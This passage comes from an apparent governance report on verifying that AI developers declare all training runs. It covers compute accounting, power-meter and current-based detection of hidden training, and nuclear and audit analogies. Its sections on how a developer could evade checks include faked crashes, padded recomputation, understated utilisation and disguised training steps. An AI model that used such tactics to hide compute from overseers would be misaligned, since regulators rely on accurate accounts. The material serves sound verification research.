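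She should also give each job a chance of being picked in proportion to the computing the developer declared for it. A developer could put most of its false inference into a few enormous jobs, and a sample that gave each of millions of jobs an equal chance would probably miss them. With proportional sampling, the rule described earlier for chips applies: if false jobs made up 1 per cent of the declared computing, 300 picks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

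Re-execution can also confirm declared computations that never took place. If 1,000 customers ask the same question, the developer can compute the answer once, send it to all of them and declare 1,000 separate computations, all of which would pass the test. The verifier would have to look for repeated questions and random seeds, and compare the log with the network traffic or power use at the time. She might also check that the customers exist, since a developer could invent questions to match answers it had generated months earlier.

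Genuine inference can also serve an undeclared purpose, such as distilling a new model. The verifier would find that the inference took place as described and would have to look for the new model's training elsewhere.

### Why passing every test does not rule out another run

Tests of declared runs, like tests of submitted models, can't show whether the developer has left any out. If ten declared runs all pass, they would still pass if there were an undeclared eleventh, because it would not change their data, checkpoints or proofs.

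The same is true if the hidden run started from a declared one. The developer can copy a checkpoint halfway through the base model's training and use it to start training another model on other chips. The original run continues, and the verifier can re-run every segment of the original run's log without finding evidence of the copy.

Limits on compute have this problem too. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a registered run can't exceed its declared number of FLOP, but no running total is kept for a run that the developer never registered. To learn anything about such a run, the verifier has to compare the compute that the declared workloads needed with the total compute that the chips performed.

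## Adding up the compute and judging what is unexplained

Researchers call this comparison compute accounting. As an equation it is short:

unexplained remainder = (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time) − verified declared work

The part in brackets is all the computation the chips did. Peak speed is the number of FLOP a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieved. If the remainder is smaller than the smallest training run the rules cover, the developer can't have done such a run on those chips. If it is larger, the developer could have done one, but there may be an innocent explanation.

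The verifier should subtract only declared work that she has tested, since a false entry could hide a run. If the remainder is negative, the developer has declared more work than the chips seem to have done. Either the verifier has underestimated how much work the chips did, or some of the declared work never took place.

She gets the number of chips from sales records and inspections, and the time from power meters. Chipmakers publish peak speeds, which differ by number format. Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones. Utilisation is the hardest figure to establish. Baker and colleagues say it can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software.

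### How closely the account has to balance

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, each with a top 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that speed for ninety days, or 7.776 million seconds. Together they do

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the verifier can explain 95 per cent of this compute, the remaining 5 per cent is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a training run above the EU's threshold of 10^25. She has to get the remainder below about 3.3 per cent to rule out a run of that size. One million such chips would do about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, so she would have to explain all but 0.8 per cent of that to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP.

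Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set a limit on training compute. The limits range from 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty to 10^27 FLOP in two others.

| Smallest run to rule out | Largest acceptable remainder, 100,000 chips for 90 days | Largest acceptable remainder, 1 million chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.33% | 0.008% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3% | 0.08% |
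| 10^26 FLOP | 33% | 0.8% |
| 10^27 FLOP | More than these chips did in total | 8% |

A million chips is realistic for a single company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the same share today would be two to three million H100-equivalents.

Monthly accounting wouldn't make these percentages easier to reach, because a developer could spread a hidden run evenly over the year. The verifier should also carry each remainder forward. For the 100,000 chips, a remainder of 2 per cent looks harmless in one quarter, but over four quarters it adds up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

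The calculations so far have used a utilisation of exactly 40 per cent. If the verifier knows only that it was between 35 and 45 per cent, the 100,000 chips did between 2.7 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The total could be wrong by 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in either direction, almost four times the run she wants to rule out, even if she has tested every declared workload perfectly. For the million chips, the possible error is 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. To meet the targets of 3.3 and 0.8 per cent, she would have to know the utilisation to within about 1.3 percentage points for the smaller fleet and 0.3 percentage points for the larger.

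Averaging over many chips reduces only independent random errors. If each of 100,000 utilisation readings were independently wrong by about 5 points at random, the error in their average would be about 5/√100,000, or 0.016 points. But if the verifier assumes 40 per cent for all the chips and the true figure is 45, she is wrong by 5 points however many chips she includes and however long she watches them. Such systematic errors have many possible causes. When Meta trained Llama 3, for example, it noticed that the training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

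The other terms in the equation also have errors. Suppose the chip count and peak speed could each be wrong by 1 per cent, the utilisation by 3 per cent of its value, and the running time by 0.5 per cent. Independent, accidental errors of these sizes typically combine to about 3.4 per cent. If the developer can push them all in its favour, they add up to 5.5 per cent, so a verifier who suspects cheating should plan for the larger figure.

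### Operations that the chips perform twice

Confusing model utilisation with hardware utilisation can create a large unexplained remainder even when nothing is hidden. Model utilisation counts only the operations the model needs, while hardware utilisation counts every operation the chips perform, including repeats.

Training often repeats calculations. The model makes its predictions in the forward pass, and the backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass to work out how to change the weights. Storing all of these results takes a lot of memory, and reading them back can take longer than calculating them again, so developers often discard some and recompute them when needed.

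Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 10^25 FLOP but makes the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. If the hardware utilisation is 60 per cent, the model utilisation is 40 per cent. A verifier gets the larger number by measuring what the chips did, and the smaller by calculating from the model's size and the amount of data. If the verifier subtracts the second from the first, an honest developer appears to have an unexplained 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

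A dishonest developer could use the same gap to hide a model. It could keep the intermediate results in memory, do the run with 10^25 FLOP, use the other 5 × 10^24 for the hidden model and call the difference recomputation. The verifier could check this by reading the training code, or by re-running a segment and counting the operations. It can also estimate roughly how much recomputation is plausible. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass once adds about a third to the run's compute. A developer that claims recomputation added half should have to explain what else it repeated.

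Inference has no backward pass and normally no recomputation, so the two kinds of utilisation are the same.

### Three ways to fill in the equation

Baker and colleagues describe three methods that use sensors outside the chips. Each relies on a different assumption to get around the problem of utilisation.

| Method | How the verifier estimates the total | What she lets the declared work explain | Main source of error |
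|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficiency | She counts the hours in which chips were busy | The hours the work would take if the developer ran it efficiently | The best achievable utilisation is uncertain |
| Measure energy | She converts electricity use into operations | The declared operations, plus a limited allowance for recomputation | The energy needed for an operation varies |
| Match patterns | She counts the hours in which chips were busy | The hours in which the sensor readings fit a workload she has tested | A developer may be able to imitate the readings |

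With the efficiency method, the verifier divides the declared operations by the number a chip would perform in an hour at the assumed model utilisation. A run of 10^25 FLOP accounts for 7.0 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, but only 5.6 million at 50 per cent, which Baker and colleagues say developers commonly achieve in training. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent and an honest developer achieves 40, the developer has 1.4 million hours it can't explain. If she assumes 40 and a dishonest developer secretly achieves 50, it has 1.4 million hours to spare, enough for another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high figure to be safe, which puts the burden on honest developers with slower software.

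With the energy method, the verifier estimates compute by multiplying the electricity used by the number of operations the chip does per unit of energy. That number depends on the workload, so a reading may fit several explanations. Suppose one server used enough energy for either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server used enough for either 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer says it ran A on the first and B on the second, for a total of 200 operations. In fact it ran B on the first and A on the second, for a total of 400. It can produce the results for the 200 it declared and keep the other 200 secret. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only explanations in which the developer assigned its jobs to servers about as efficiently as possible.

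The efficiency and energy methods don't combine well for training because their cautious versions make different assumptions about recomputation. The efficiency method assumes that the developer does whatever makes training fastest, which usually includes some recomputation, while the energy method assumes none.

The pattern method has done well in early tests, at least at telling training from inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a graphics chip drew over 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work (idling and inference), so it needed no examples of cheating. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training, the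 monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

So far, researchers have only simulated detecting training from a whole data centre's power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rhythm that training steps produce in a site's power use. They tried eight ways to disguise training, and only drastically varying the amount of work in each step succeeded. This hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, models trained with this disguise also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same quality.

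These results are useful if a developer has declared that a cluster does only inference. They are less useful for clusters that also do declared training, because the verifier then has to tell one training run from another.

### How much work a power meter can miss

The energy method comes closest to measuring total compute directly. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work the method could miss. It treats the meter as perfect because random noise in the readings averages out over time. Uncertainty about the energy used per operation does not average out, because the developer controls most of what determines it.

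On an A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved; multiplying zeros, for instance, takes less energy. If the verifier allows for the high end of this range, a developer could do its declared work at the low end and use the difference for hidden 8-bit operations, which take about half a picojoule each.

The hidden work could amount to at most 1.16 times what the chip could do in the declared format running at full speed for the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations are faster. This upper limit assumes that every factor favors the developer as much as possible at once. In a test, the researchers ran two jobs that used the same energy, one of which hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

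The verifier can do better if she knows more. Each row below adds one piece of knowledge to those above it.

| What the verifier knows besides the power reading | Most hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work costs at least as much energy as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
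| That the chip was in use throughout, so it never cooled down | 0.059 |

The verifier also has to know the chip's clock speed to get from the first figure to the second, and no method for checking that speed is ready for use. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the declared work leaves the figure at about 1. The third row is an assumption about what a cheat would want to compute, and the verifier can't confirm that assumption with a meter.

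Even the best figure, 5.9 per cent, is too large for the example of 100,000 chips. If it held for every H100 in the fleet, the developer could hide up to 4.5 × 10^25 operations in ninety days. This is more than 5.9 per cent of the operations the chips actually performed, because the percentage refers to what they could have done at full speed. It is also unclear whether the figure would hold. Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the chips' own energy counters, whereas an outside meter would also pick up power losses and cooling. They don't offer a version for a whole data centre, where the developer could choose how to spread the declared work over the chips.

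### What fills a real developer's account

The tests described earlier work best on large pre-training runs, but these are a small part of what developers do. In the newest published breakdown, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went on the final training runs of models it released. The shares were 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

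The rest went on experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and training models that the companies never released. A verifier is looking for those unreleased models, but the breakdown doesn't separate them from the other items. For OpenAI, the rest was about $4.5 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million, or 0.3 per cent of that amount.

Serving customers takes another large share of compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, so inference was about 40 per cent of the two together. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. One per cent of that $50 billion would rent 250 million H100-hours at $2 each, enough for 3.6 × 10^26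 FLOP.

These figures measure money rather than FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that research probably gets fewer FLOP per dollar than a final training run, because chips wait between experiments, jobs fail and staff stop to fix bugs. The verifier therefore can't apply one utilisation figure to the whole company.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest to account for. It involves a lot of inference, so utilisation is low, but outsiders don't seem to know how low. Denain and Wu use a range of 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. The research model in the earlier example took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 42 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. If the developer claimed only 10 per cent utilisation, the same work would account for 169 million hours. The difference of about 126 million hours is enough for a hidden run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A power meter might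 expose the false claim, since chips at 40 per cent should draw more power than chips at 10 per cent, but a count of busy hours would not.

A developer could also hide work in time reported as lost to crashes. If a run saves a checkpoint every hour, a crash destroys half an hour of computing on average. Three crashes a day would waste about 6 per cent of the chips' time, almost twice the 3.3 per cent that the verifier can leave unexplained. After a crash the developer repeats the lost steps, so the lost work leaves no checkpoint of its own. A developer could therefore invent a crash, do the steps only once and use the time saved for something else. The verifier would want hardware logs of each failure, and she should ask for an explanation if one cluster fails far more often than others like it.

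Idle time is easier to check with power meters.

The table below is an invented account for the 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours over ninety days. It shows how much each kind of work might contribute to the error.

| Use | Share of chip-hours | Possible error in that share | Effect on the whole account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer inference | 40% | 5% | 2.0 points |
| Experiments | 25% | 10% | 2.5 points |
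| Reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 20% | 15% | 3.0 points |
| Large pre-training runs | 10% | 1% | 0.1 points |
| Idle and failed time | 5% | 20% | 1.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 8.6 points |

If all the errors were in the developer's favour, it would have 18.6 million hours to spare, enough for a run of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Proving every pre-training run perfectly would reduce the total by only a tenth of a percentage point. On these numbers, better tests for experiments and reinforcement learning would help far more.

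The verifier can also reduce the amount of compute she has to account for. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing some chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can answer text questions but can't efficiently take part in a large training run, so the verifier doesn't have to know what it was computing. If 60,000 of the 100,000 chips were in such groups, the other 40,000 would do about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and she could rule out a 10^25 FLOP run on them by explaining all but 8 per cent of that total. Scher and Thiergart think this is possible with existing equipment, but the outside connections may be too slow for images and video. Training methods that need less communication could also make the groups useful for large training runs, and the groups could still generate synthetic data for a hidden model elsewhere.

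### What to do about a remainder

The verifier can learn little about the cause from a total of 5 per cent unexplained, so she should first find out where the missing hours are. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 3,250 H100s for ninety days. If those chips did nothing else, almost all of their work would be unexplained while the rest of the account balanced. If she had instead overestimated utilisation everywhere, every cluster would be short by a similar amount. Separate accounts for each cluster and each week can therefore reveal a hidden run that is too small to stand out in the company's total. The developer could respond by taking a few per cent of the time on every chip, but the hidden run would then have to keep stopping and starting on a very large number of machines.

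Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with the verifier asking for an explanation. The explanation should resolve many of the remainders, for example when someone forgot to declare a batch of experiments. Arms-control agreements have used permanent commissions of experts so that the two sides can settle such misunderstandings before they become accusations.

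If the developer's explanation isn't good enough, the inspector can test more of the work on the clusters in question, inspect the machines, and interview more of the people who run them. The International Atomic Energy Agency sometimes responds to an ambiguous result by taking a complete new inventory of a nuclear site, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see some value in the expense because it gives the developer a reason to keep good records.

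After that, the checks would begin to expose secrets. Tests that normally report only pass or fail could report more detail. The developer's own employees could compare the declaration with what they know, and in the end the verifier might read the code herself. In an extreme case, she could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day in computing, before counting the customers who lose service. A pause also wouldn't stop a run on chips she doesn't know about.

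Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous cases. Without them, a developer might commit many small violations, each too uncertain to punish. Refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation.

In some cases, part of the compute will still be unexplained after all these checks, and the verifier should then report how much. For example, the report could state that between 1 and 4 per cent is unexplained, and that the largest training run that could fit within that amount is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Readers could then compare that figure with the legal threshold. This is more informative than "We found no evidence of undeclared training", which would be true after either a careful or a lazy investigation.

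### What false alarms cost

The verifier has to decide how large a remainder must be before she acts. Suppose that honest accounts for the 100,000 chips have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. If she acts on any remainder above 3.3 per cent, she will wrongly suspect about one honest account in twenty. But she will also miss about half of the hidden runs that use exactly 3.3 per cent, because errors can reduce the apparent remainder as well as increase it. To catch 19 in 20 of those runs while still suspecting only one honest account in twenty, she needs a standard deviation of about 1 per cent, roughly a third of the size of the hidden run.

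Continuous monitoring of many chips can produce a very large number of false alarms. Kimpson's current monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is very good for a single chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, though, and the verifier could watch for longer before deciding. In the simulated data centre, Kimpson and colleagues accepted false alarms in 1 per cent of cases for their basic test, but only 0.1 per cent when they watched for a day.

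False alarms take up investigators' time, expose secrets, and might make honest developers change how they work. For example, a company that answers customers very quickly may have to leave its chips partly unused, which looks like waste in the accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume a utilisation that developers can reach in practice rather than a theoretical maximum, and offer technical help to those that fall short. Between rival states, such help could give away valuable know-how. Banning recomputation would also simplify the accounts, but it would make training substantially less efficient.

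### Whether anyone has tried it

Nobody appears to have published a full account of this kind for a real AI cluster. The closest published exercise is *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), which studied how far AI data centres could reduce their power demand when the grid needs it. It used public records from 17 working clusters over about six months, and tried to match each job's running time with a record of how long the job had waited to start. Over the whole period, the matched jobs covered only 58.8 per cent of the chip-hours. In a shorter window with better records, they covered all but about 109 chip-hours out of 251.88 million.

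The first result left 41 per cent of the chip-hours unmatched, which the study attributes to gaps in the data, so unmatched chip-hours are not necessarily evidence of a hidden run. The second result shows that a large operator's records can agree with each other almost perfectly. But both sets of records came from the operator, and a hidden run with an ordinary job record would also have matched.

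A sensible first trial would use a cluster whose owner has nothing to hide and is willing to show the verifier everything, perhaps at a university or a national laboratory. Any compute left unexplained would then be an error in the method, and researchers could find out how much of it comes from utilisation, failed jobs or poor records. They could also hide a training run of known size in the cluster and test whether a second team, working only from the account, could find it.

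## How sure a verifier could be that nothing is missing

Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already have to judge whether a list is complete. Inspectors decide whether a state has declared all its uranium and plutonium, and auditors decide whether a company's accounts include all its debts. Neither can prove that nothing is missing, but both have learned to look beyond what the state or company shows them.

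### What nuclear inspectors learned from Iraq

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors mainly checked that these declarations were correct by measuring the material at each declared site and comparing it with the site's records. Richard Hooper, who managed the later reforms, wrote for the IAEA (2003) that this work relied on a "tacit assumption" that a state's first report was complete.

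In 1991, soon after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had an extensive secret weapons programme, according to the IAEA. Iraq already had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but the IAEA acknowledges that its system had focused mainly on what states declared. Inspectors could have correctly measured all the material at the declared sites and still missed the programme.

The discovery also started an argument about what the IAEA was allowed to do. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* calls the earlier, narrower view of its authority "ill-founded". A document reproduced by the Acronym Institute explains that the existing agreements gave the IAEA the right to verify completeness but limited tools for doing so. Legislators could avoid a similar argument about AI by giving the verifier an explicit right to search for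 omissions.

The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that states adopt individually, gave the IAEA better tools. It gives inspectors information about a state's whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site. States must also report related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can collect samples outside declared sites, and they compare all this information with satellite images, trade journals and tips from third parties.

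South Africa's first nuclear declaration was an early test. The country signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991, and within days the IAEA's member states asked for a check that the declaration was complete, as recorded in the IAEA's *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations*. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how a team arrived that November, examined operating and accounting records from the years when the plants had been running, and determined the type and quantity of the nuclear material. The team needed extensive help from the South African authorities to get access to closed plants and old archives.

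In March 1993, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had completed six of seven planned nuclear devices and later dismantled them. The IAEA added weapons experts to the team and widened its task to cover the former weapons programme, von Baeckmann and colleagues report. Even with the government's help, the records couldn't show exactly how much highly enriched uranium the country had made. Nobody knew precisely how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant had discarded with its waste, so an early outside estimate left an uncertainty of 256 kilograms, when 25 kilograms could be enough for a bomb by the IAEA's rule of thumb.

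North Korea also cooperated at first, but it cooperated less as inspectors found inconsistencies. In 2003 the IAEA still couldn't say whether North Korea's first declaration was complete. But the inspectors had found that their measurements didn't match the declaration, which was enough to warn other states.

Hooper concluded that nobody can settle whether anything is missing without a high level of cooperation from the state. A verifier of AI models should expect to need similar cooperation from the developer, particularly for anything the developer did before monitoring began.

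The IAEA words its findings accordingly. Its most favourable finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to its glossary, the IAEA draws this conclusion when it has evaluated all the relevant information and found no indications of diverted material or undeclared activities. Figures published by Hiroshima for Peace in 2023 show 72 states with this conclusion. The IAEA was still evaluating another 60 for anything undeclared, and 45 had no Additional Protocol in force. For both groups, it concluded only that the declared material remained in peaceful use.

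An AI verifier could likewise issue two findings, one about the declared models and one about undeclared ones. A developer that let the verifier test its models but not search for others would get only the first finding.

### How much material can go missing unnoticed

Inspectors at a nuclear plant calculate the material unaccounted for by taking the opening stock, adding what came in, and subtracting what went out and what is left. The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. Nuclear Engineering International gives errors of 1 to 10 per cent for instruments that measure material without altering it, and 0.1 to 1 per cent for laboratory analysis.

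The IAEA therefore tests whether measurement error could explain the missing amount, and generally allows a false alarm in about 1 per cent of cases where nothing was taken. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the errors in its account have a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent of that, or 40 kilograms. To keep false alarms at 1 per cent, inspectors can act only if more than 93 kilograms seem to be missing. If someone took 8 kilograms, which the IAEA considers potentially enough for a bomb, the test would raise an alarm less than 2 per cent of the time. The chance of an alarm would reach 90 per cent only if someone took about 144 kilograms, or 18 times as much.

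A thief who takes less nuclear material than the usual measurement error doesn't have to falsify any measurements. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). A developer could hide a training run in the same way, inside the unexplained remainder of a compute account.

Since the balance is such a weak test for large plants, inspectors also use seals, cameras and random checks of individual items. For random checks, the IAEA usually chooses a sample size that gives a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detection. If ten of 1,000 containers were empty, inspectors would have to open 23 to have a 20 per cent chance of finding an empty one, and 206 to have a 90 per cent chance. A verifier who reports finding nothing missing should therefore also report how likely her checks were to detect a gap.

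### How financial auditors look for omissions

To check that a recorded purchase is real, a financial auditor starts from the ledger and looks for the invoice and delivery note. This check can't reveal purchases that the company left out of the ledger, so to find those, the auditor starts from delivery notes and looks for each one in the ledger.

Auditors worry particularly about unrecorded debts because leaving them out makes a company look healthier. An auditor checking accounts for a year ending in December looks at what the company paid in the following January and February. If it paid in February for goods that arrived in December, the debt should be in the December accounts. The auditor may also write to regular suppliers to ask what they are owed, including suppliers the company says it owes nothing.

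The same approach could help with a training run that ended in December. In February, the company may be paying to store a set of very large files, comparing a new model with its old ones, or giving staff permission to use the new model. The verifier could trace each of these activities back to the run that produced the model, then check whether that run is on the December list.

Auditors also require a signed statement from management. Under FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580 Written representations*, an auditing standard first used for accounts from 2010, managers must confirm that they have provided all relevant information and recorded all transactions. The FRC says such statements are necessary but aren't sufficient evidence on their own. ICAEW's *Written representations in an ISA audit* adds that other evidence isn't sufficient without the statement either. Some were concerned that the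 draft international standard made it sound as if auditors simply received what managers provided, but IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* says this was never the intention. A verifier of AI developers could likewise refuse to issue any finding until an executive has signed such a statement, and still do her own search whatever the executive signs.

### What carries over to AI

| Existing check | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difference |
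|---|---|---|
| Comparing a state's supply of nuclear material with its declared programme | Comparing the chips' total computation with the declared workloads | Inspectors can weigh stored material again, but nobody can measure last year's computation again |
| Following sensitive equipment from the manufacturer | Following chips from the factory | Developers already have millions of chips from before any such system |
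| Wiping surfaces to collect particles | Searching disks, backups and logs | Deleted weights leave no physical residue to collect |
| Matching delivery notes to the ledger | Matching job records to the declaration | The developer usually produces the job records itself |
| Writing to banks and suppliers | Asking chip sellers and cloud companies | They know about chips but seldom know which models ran on them |

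Unlike uranium, model weights can be copied. If a state secretly gives away 25 kilograms of uranium, inspectors may notice the loss, but a developer can give away a copy of a model and still have the original. The developer can also delete a model before an inspection and restore it later from a drive hidden elsewhere.

Nuclear work can leave particles on walls and equipment, and laboratories can analyse individual particles a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. A chip that has spent three months training a secret model carries no such trace, because the heat dissipates and the next job overwrites the memory. Prompt inspection therefore matters more for AI than for uranium. A verifier who arrives a year late can't recover the evidence from the hardware and has to rely on whatever records somebody kept.

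Suppliers are also less useful as witnesses here than in a financial audit. An unpaid supplier will complain, and its own books show the debt. But a developer that trains a secret model on its own chips owes nobody for the model itself, and its power bill doesn't show what the chips computed.

### Combining several checks

After a verifier has searched the job logs, read the power meters and interviewed staff, her confidence that nothing is missing should depend on how likely a hidden run was to begin with, how often each check would find one, and whether several checks could fail for the same reason.

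Suppose she starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer has hidden a run. Three checks would each detect such a run with probability 70, 60 and 50 per cent, and none of them finds anything. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss a real hidden run is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. The chance that there is a hidden run after all is then

(0.1 × 0.06) / (0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9) ≈ 0.007,

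or about 0.7 per cent. The 0.9 is the chance that the developer is honest, in which case the checks find nothing. The calculation ignores false alarms.

But if all three checks rely on the same records, a developer can defeat them all by falsifying those records. If the checks succeed or fail together and amount to a single 70 per cent check, the remaining chance that something is missing is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.9), or about 3 per cent. The verifier should then be no more confident than if she had done only the best check.

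Partial dependence between the checks is more realistic. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer with a hidden run has found a way to defeat every check at once, for example by moving the work to unlisted chips. The remaining chance of a hidden run is then about 1.7 per cent after the three checks, and adding more checks of the same kind could never reduce it below 1.1 per cent. To get lower, the verifier needs a check that would still work if all the others had failed.

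The starting figure of 10 per cent is invented, and sensible people could disagree about it. With a starting figure of 50 per cent, the three independent checks would leave a 5.7 per cent chance of a hidden run. Rival states may therefore draw different conclusions from the same clean inspection. Publishing the detection rates separately would let each side use its own starting figure.

The detection rates also depend on how the developer hides the run. If it uses a secret data centre, job logs and power meters on known chips can't detect the run, and only the staff interviews might. If the interviews find nothing, a 5.3 per cent chance of a hidden run remains. A verifier should therefore do the calculation separately for each route a developer could take. The IAEA does something similar in its acquisition path analysis, which works out every technically plausible way a state could obtain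 bomb material, without judging whether the state intends to do so.

Since a developer will choose the least-watched route, the verifier should focus where detection is weakest. In the earlier example, she had a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation on three routes but only 20 per cent on the fourth. If she could move staff and money to get a 60 per cent chance on every route, her average would fall from 72.5 to 60 per cent, but she would catch a careful cheat three times as often. In practice this may mean fewer tests of declared training runs and more effort on finding unlisted chips.

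Baker and colleagues expect that a full version of any one of their six approaches could verify compliance by itself, so the others would provide backup. They rely heavily on the approaches being independent of one another, but a state that owns the data centres, pays the engineers and guards the buildings could interfere with several of them at once.

### The proposed levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They warn about "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. Only the top two levels address undisclosed training runs.

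| Level | What the auditors do | What they could detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Spend weeks or a few months on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | No undisclosed systems or runs | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months or longer on systems and company practices, with internal documents, some compute records and interviews | No undisclosed runs or "shadow" systems | Early to mid-2026 |
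| AAL-3, high | Work with the company for years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Major undisclosed runs, if the compute accounting is good enough | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Monitor continuously, with protected logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Even relatively small hidden runs and inference jobs | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that significant investment begins soon. Brundage and colleagues call both dates uncertain and say that AAL-4 currently appears infeasible.

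They also give an example of what auditors might conclude at each level. At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-3, they could confirm that there were "no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". A reader who mistook the first conclusion for the second would wrongly believe that the auditors had searched for hidden models.

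Some published work in late 2026 already goes beyond AAL-1. METR's team inside Anthropic has lasting access and can talk to staff, which resembles parts of AAL-2 and AAL-3. But its announced terms don't include a full accounting of compute, so the team couldn't issue the AAL-3 finding on undisclosed runs.

An AAL-3 audit also depends on the monitoring equipment working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high. For AAL-4, they want several audit teams that share no dependencies, which would reduce the risk of checks failing together. AAL-4 would also involve attacking the verification system to find its weaknesses and taking apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Even then, a completely new method of evasion could succeed.

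The proposed dates look optimistic. Nobody appears to have published a full compute account for a real AI cluster, and the engineers who think frontier training can be proven expect a usable demonstration of one kind of training around mid-2029. AAL-4 might not need that method, but it would need something that nobody has yet shown to work.

The cost estimates may be low too. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million a year at the higher levels. At $30,000 a chip, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, so monitoring equipment for them would cost $30 million even at just 1 per cent of the price of the chips. That is still small compared with the developer's spending on computing.

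They recommend that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what she can't see, as financial auditors sometimes do. This would help at any level, because a company with a hidden model otherwise has an incentive to refuse. Someone would have to judge whether a refusal was justified, since some of the information is dangerous to share. They also suggest rewarding employees who report unaccounted-for computing.

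### Models that a compute account would miss

Even a very good compute account would cover only work done on known chips after monitoring began, so it would leave out several kinds of model.

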